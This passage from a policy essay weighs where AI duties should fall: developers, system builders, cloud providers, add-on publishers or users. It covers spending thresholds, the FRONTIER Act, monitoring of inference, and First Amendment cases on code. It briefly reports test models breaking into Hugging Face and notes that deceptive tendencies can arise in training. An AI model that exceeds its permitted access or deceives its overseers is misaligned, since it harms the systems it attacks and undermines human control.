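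## Can the duty fall on the developer, the system builder or the add-on instead?

Compute thresholds and capability tests both assess a model and usually place duties on whoever trained it. A legislature could instead regulate large AI companies as a whole, or put duties on the firm that builds an agent, the cloud company that runs it or the person who publishes the add-on. It could also punish harmful use. These approaches can cover systems that a count of training operations misses, but only if the authorities can find whoever is responsible.

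### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying the law to companies that spend a lot on AI research. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

The duties would then extend to all the company's risky activities. They could cover an agent made up of hundreds of small models, none of which reached a compute threshold, or a model the company used only internally to trade on financial markets. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe two models that are dangerous only in combination. One is a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of pathogens, and the other is a much weaker model with that knowledge. Both might pass under a rule that applied to each model separately.

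Regulating the company also avoids arguments over what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model, so someone has to decide whether an old model with a better scaffold is new. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the company would report at regular intervals on major new abilities in anything it trains, stores or runs, whether they came from new parameters, a new tool or a longer running time.

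They compare this to banking, where products change quickly and a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, stays the same after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it once. A hosted model is more like the bank's product, since the company hosting it can add tools at any time. An open-weight model fits neither comparison well, because people who download it can change their copies and the developer can't.

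In his 2024 essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Ball gave another reason to prefer a threshold based on company size. Compute is a cost that companies try to reduce even without regulation, but most companies want to grow, so they are less likely to shrink to avoid regulation. This is a good argument for a revenue threshold, but a weaker one for the research-spending threshold that he and Ramakrishnan later proposed, because research is also a cost. A company that finds a cheaper way to do research could fall below the threshold without trying to evade it.

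### Who falls outside a spending threshold

A developer might split its research among several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that American law already has ways to treat linked companies as one, including the common-control tests in banking. Only five to ten American firms work at the frontier, so a sham reorganisation would be easy to notice.

That is convincing, provided the statute properly defines the links between companies. Ball's own draft law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), sets a spending threshold of $1 billion over three years. It adds up the spending of all affiliates and treats a 25 percent share of the votes as control. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also adds up affiliates' spending, but defines affiliates as companies linked "through an intermediary". Read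 literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. This is presumably a drafting slip that Congress could easily fix before passing the bill.

A spending threshold can narrow a law's coverage, as it does in the FRONTIER Act. To count as a large frontier developer, a company must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Over the previous three years, it and its affiliates must also have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A higher tier, which brings assessments by licensed outside organisations, starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. In a statement from the office of the bill's sponsor, Obernolte, Congressman Scott Franklin said that tying coverage to research investment spares smaller innovators.

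The bill requires a large developer's safety framework to cover each of its frontier models, so the framework could leave out a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a more useful hybrid, in which training one model above the threshold brings all of a company's risky activities under the law. The FRONTIER Act also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. That would keep the number of regulated companies small, but it wouldn't help if better algorithms let dangerous models stay under the compute threshold.

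Small, efficient developers are a harder problem for a spending threshold. The example model cost about $4.2 million to train, so a company could train it more than 200 times before its chip costs alone reached $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They still think the leading companies would need their own rules. That seems right, but add-ons help to spread abilities to those weaker models.

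Their sample wording also has a gap for firms that build only scaffolds. It counts spending on activity intended to "develop or train" advanced models. A company could spend $2 billion on agent software for other firms' models, and arguably none of it would count. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't cover that company either, because the company would never have trained a frontier model. A legislature could fix this by counting spending on systems too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI to include systems as well as models, if their performance is no more than a year behind the best.

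*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that advised Governor Newsom, warns that company-level thresholds may cover huge businesses that are only exploring AI. A threshold based on AI spending avoids most of this problem, because a supermarket chain's grocery sales don't count towards it. Including AI systems would bring back some of the problem, because a bank that builds a customer-service chatbot is building one.

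In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, some LawAI staff (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) agreed with the California group that compute, combined with other measures, was "at present" better than a developer-level threshold. They wrote in April 2025, three months before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, so they were responding to the general idea and not to that proposal. They argued that the special risks of advanced models come from the models themselves, whereas the companies that make them vary considerably. They added that a model with more training compute tends to perform better with any fixed amount of inference.

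Compute still tracks ability in that sense, but "at present" was an important qualification. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the American compute threshold, although any plausible spending threshold would have covered the company. The two camps' positions also overlap. The California group's final report recommends against using training compute alone, and Ball and Ramakrishnan are open to combining it with a spending test.

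Open-weight models remain hard to regulate under either approach, because a company loses control of the parameters once it releases them. Goemans and colleagues list open-weight models and decentralised development among the main limits of regulating by company.

### Duties on the firm that builds the system

Most products built on AI models, such as language-learning apps and legal assistants, don't make the underlying model much more capable, so Goemans and colleagues see little reason to make the providers follow frontier safety practices. But if a coding assistant or general-purpose agent is far more capable than its base model, they think the firm that built it is in the best position to take at least some of the responsibility. That firm could test the system and add safeguards much as model developers do.

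Giving the duty to the system builder makes sense because the builder knows which tools the agent has, and the model's developer can't test a product it has never seen. But the builder may know little about how the developer trained the model or what its safety tests covered. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to explain the purpose and limits of their tests to builders.

The difficulty is finding the right builders. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, an essay on the Great American AI Act, estimates that developers release dozens of significant frontier models a year, while people build hundreds of thousands of AI systems and probably millions. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, look for ways to pick out the few that matter. They want a criterion that tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to game and doesn't include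 too many firms. None of their candidates does all four:

| Criterion | Advantage | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The builder's revenue or staff | Easy to measure | Has little to do with risk |
| Compute used for the modification | Easy to measure | Misses cheap changes, and a builder can stop just below the limit |
| Fine-tuning on weapons-related data | Targets some of the riskiest changes | Hard to separate from ordinary biology, and misses scaffolds |
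| Rise in inference cost | Probably tracks some risks | Applies only to some add-ons |
| Compute-equivalent gain | Reduces the improvement to one number | Difficult to measure and interpret |
| Better results on capability tests | Probably tracks some risks | Someone has to test the finished system |

Williams and colleagues suggest combining several criteria. A builder would have duties only if it modified a model that the law already covered, and either knowingly weakened the model's safeguards significantly or had another reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on dangerous tasks or heavy use of compute. The builder would then have to register, and show either that it hadn't raised the risk too far or that it had dealt with the problem.

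This would keep the number of regulated builders small, but it wouldn't cover the agent in the first test case, whose base model is below every threshold. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a less advanced model could become dangerous with enough enhancement. They leave such models out because they don't want rules for builders to extend the law to models it wouldn't otherwise cover. A legislature worried about scaffolds could make an exception and cover systems that match a regulated model at a named dangerous task.

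The law would also have to define the base model's performance. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 37 points with the setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so a firm that sold that setup could look responsible for the whole gain or for none of it, depending on the baseline. A fairer baseline would be the same model in a good public scaffold with the same token budget, so that the builder would have duties only for what its own work added.

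Regulators could start with firms that sell agents for hacking or biological research, or that advertise unusually good test results. This would take few resources, although some firms would stop publishing their results. The company that hosts the base model could help, because it bills customers for their tokens and knows which customers run very long jobs.

Aviation has a similar arrangement. Anyone who makes a major change to a certified aircraft, such as fitting new wingtips, needs a supplemental type certificate. The regulator approves both the part and its effect on the whole aircraft. Minor changes face lighter requirements. But the aviation authority has already certified the original aircraft, whereas a regulator examining a modified AI model would often have no approved original to compare it with.

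US states may be able to create such duties even if Congress takes over regulating models. The Great American AI Act would override state laws that specifically regulate model development. It defines a model as a set of parameters, and according to *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, state laws on deployed systems would generally survive. The essay responds to the legal analyst Charlie Bullock, who reads the override more broadly, so the courts might have to settle the question.

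### Duties on cloud companies

Many agents run on rented chips, so a law could put duties on the companies that rent out the chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Executive Order 14110 placed reporting duties on cloud providers with clusters that had fast networking and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100 chips running at their peak. The hacking attempt described earlier would take one H100 about seven hours, so a threshold meant to find large training runs is far too high to cover this kind of use.

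Goemans and colleagues describe three things a cloud company could do:

- It could check customers' identities, though critics argue that this conflicts with privacy rules.
- It could automatically scan a small part of what customers do for signs of misuse. This is easier when the company hosts the model than when a customer rents chips and runs its own.
- It could watch for unusual patterns of computing. A long search for software flaws might show up, but it might also look like ordinary work.

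They think these methods would work best together. Suppose ten of a provider's million customers are preparing an attack. A scanner that catches nine of them and wrongly flags one innocent customer in a thousand would flag about 1,000 innocent customers. If the provider read a flagged customer's logs only when that customer's computing use also spiked, and 1 percent of innocent customers had such spikes, it would read the logs of about ten innocent customers. This assumes that all the attackers cause spikes and that the two kinds of false alarm are unrelated. A security firm might often trigger both, so the provider would also need to know which of its customers do legitimate security work.

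Even ten mistakes could expose ten companies' confidential work to a stranger, and the provider would have scanned many other people's activity to find those ten. Cloud companies must comply with contracts and privacy laws, and scanning adds computing costs. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring the content of private workloads would be legally and commercially viable at the necessary scale.

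Ansari is more optimistic about the technology. Of the 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference that he examined, 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But he finds that they are ready only when the provider cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. None of the 20 is adequate against a provider controlled by a capable state. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards inside a model, though the platform's controls outside it may remain. Duties on cloud providers therefore seem most useful for catching less skilled attackers and keeping records for later investigations, and they don't apply to hardware that users own.

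### An AI version of the conversion-parts clause

Gun law can treat a part as a machine gun if its maker designed it solely to convert a weapon into one. As a thought experiment, suppose a legislature adapted this for AI:

> "Regulated add-on" means any software, data or change to a model's parameters designed and intended solely to give an AI model a listed dangerous capability.

This would catch very little. The tools in Google DeepMind's Big Sleep have ordinary uses, and the whole system finds security flaws so that people can fix them. Someone who built a similar system to attack hospitals could describe it as a security-testing tool. Prosecutors would mainly catch people who had stated a harmful purpose, such as a seller who advertised a fine-tuned model to criminals for writing ransomware.

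A narrow clause works better when the product has no lawful use. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill that would make it an offence to optimise an AI model for creating child sexual abuse material. No legitimate business needs such a model, so the law can ban it without affecting ordinary developers.

If the clause said "capable of giving" instead of "designed and intended solely and exclusively to give", it would cover debuggers, web search and any software that lets a model run code. It would also cover the scaffold that Venkatraman and colleagues used to raise a small model's mathematics score. That scaffold is not specific to any subject, and someone could use the same few lines of code to solve equations or plan an attack. A registration rule this broad would apply to much of the software industry and give the regulator almost no information.

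One compromise would be to adapt American copyright law, which bans tools that are "primarily designed" to get round copy protection, have little other commercial purpose, or are marketed for that use. An equivalent AI clause could cover a scaffold built to break into networks and hide the evidence, even if its author could think of a harmless use. But security firms build similar tools to test their clients' defences, so the clause would need an exemption for authorised testing. The clause would still miss general-purpose scaffolds, which probably account for most of the gain in ability.

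### Published code as speech

Scaffolds spread mainly because people publish them, and in the United States the First Amendment may protect publication. The leading cases began with encryption software, which the government treated as a sensitive export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged rules that required him to get a licence before posting his encryption program online. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favour, holding that cryptographers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publishing them. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the ruling is not binding precedent, and the government relaxed its rules.

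In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses. The judges sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) tested the copyright law against circumvention tools. Eric Corley's magazine had posted a program that unlocked DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against publishing it, because the law targeted what the program did when a computer ran it. A law of this kind must serve a substantial government interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary.

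A scaffold's source code resembles the programs in these cases because other programmers can read and learn from it. If a court followed *Corley*, an add-on clause limited to tools with no other purpose would have a good chance of surviving. The "capable of" version would probably fail because it would restrict a lot of harmless programming. A rule requiring a licence before publication would be harder to defend than a penalty for knowingly supplying an attacker.

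Specialist data may have stronger legal protection than software. A document on how to make a virus spread more easily informs human readers even if no one gives it to a model. A ban on publishing it would restrict the information itself, and courts usually examine such bans more strictly. Model parameters are less like ordinary speech, because people can't read ideas from billions of numbers, but researchers publish them to share their work. The three cases don't settle how courts should treat parameters.

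### Duties tied to harmful use

A law against an act, such as breaking into a computer, doesn't need a threshold, so it can't become outdated the way a compute threshold does. Nobody can avoid it by rearranging a product's parts. It also leaves people free to build and publish useful tools.

The burden of regulation rises sharply if lawmakers try to prevent harmful uses of AI by regulating every important use in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. They think a small business might have had to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

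A law that applies only after harm occurs avoids that paperwork but may come too late. Negligence law has this weakness, and Williams and colleagues add that victims may struggle to prove what a developer did wrong because they can't see how the system works. Compensation is also a poor remedy when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible company is worth. Police can sometimes charge people with attempt or conspiracy before an attack succeeds, but they need evidence of intent.

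Some dangerous incidents have no human culprit. OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face, and if no person intended the break-in, a law against deliberate hacking would have had no obvious defendant. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's tendency to deceive may develop during training, which a law on use doesn't cover, and that users generally can't detect it afterwards.

Even a law against developing harmful systems may not apply until someone deploys them. According to *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a Texas law called TRAIGA forbids building AI systems meant to generate illegal deepfakes or sexual images of children. But the state's attorney general can't seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed.

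### Where there is nobody to regulate

The table applies these duties to the four test cases.

| Who has the duty | Agent software around a model | Ten firms adding 1% each | Distilled model | Private user's combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company that spends heavily on AI research | Missed if the firm only builds scaffolds | Missed if all the firms are small | Covered if a large developer distils its own model | Missed after the parameters are public |
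| The system builder | Covered if the regulator can identify the firm | Covered only if one version stands out | Covered if the builder adds a powerful scaffold | No firm to regulate |
| The cloud company | May notice long jobs on its chips | Sees ten ordinary customers | Sees an ordinary customer | No cloud company involved |
| The publisher of an add-on designed solely for harm | Missed | Missed | Missed | Could reach the supplier of specialist data |
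| Anyone who uses AI to commit a crime | Mostly after the harm | Mostly after the harm | Mostly after the harm | Mostly after the harm, if police can find the user |

Putting the duty on the system builder suits the agent case well, because the firm has customers, an address and control over the product. Regulating by company is best for distillation within a large developer, because the rules then apply however little compute the small model used.

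None of these duties works well for the ten firms. Each firm adds 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which 100 H100 chips could do in about 17 days. Williams and colleagues suggest that a compute trigger for modifications might start at 10 percent of the main threshold. In the EU that would be 10^24 FLOP, more than the ten firms use together. A rule like the one in European food law, which requires each business to know who supplied it and whom it supplied, would partly help. A firm that fine-tunes a model can easily record where it got the parameters. If it publishes its own version, it can't know everyone who downloads it, but investigators could at least trace a dangerous version back to its origins.

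When a private user puts the system together, there is no provider to regulate. The authorities could punish whoever supplied the specialist data, if supplying it was illegal, or punish the user after they commit a crime. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider restrictions on possessing sufficiently powerful models, but warn that these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

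If an attack needs physical materials, the law can put duties on the people who sell them. EU law already requires suppliers of certain chemicals used in explosives to check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose. The US government's AI Action Plan directs federally funded researchers to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers or orders. A hacker doesn't need to buy such materials, so the owners of vulnerable software have to find and fix its flaws before the hacker finds them.
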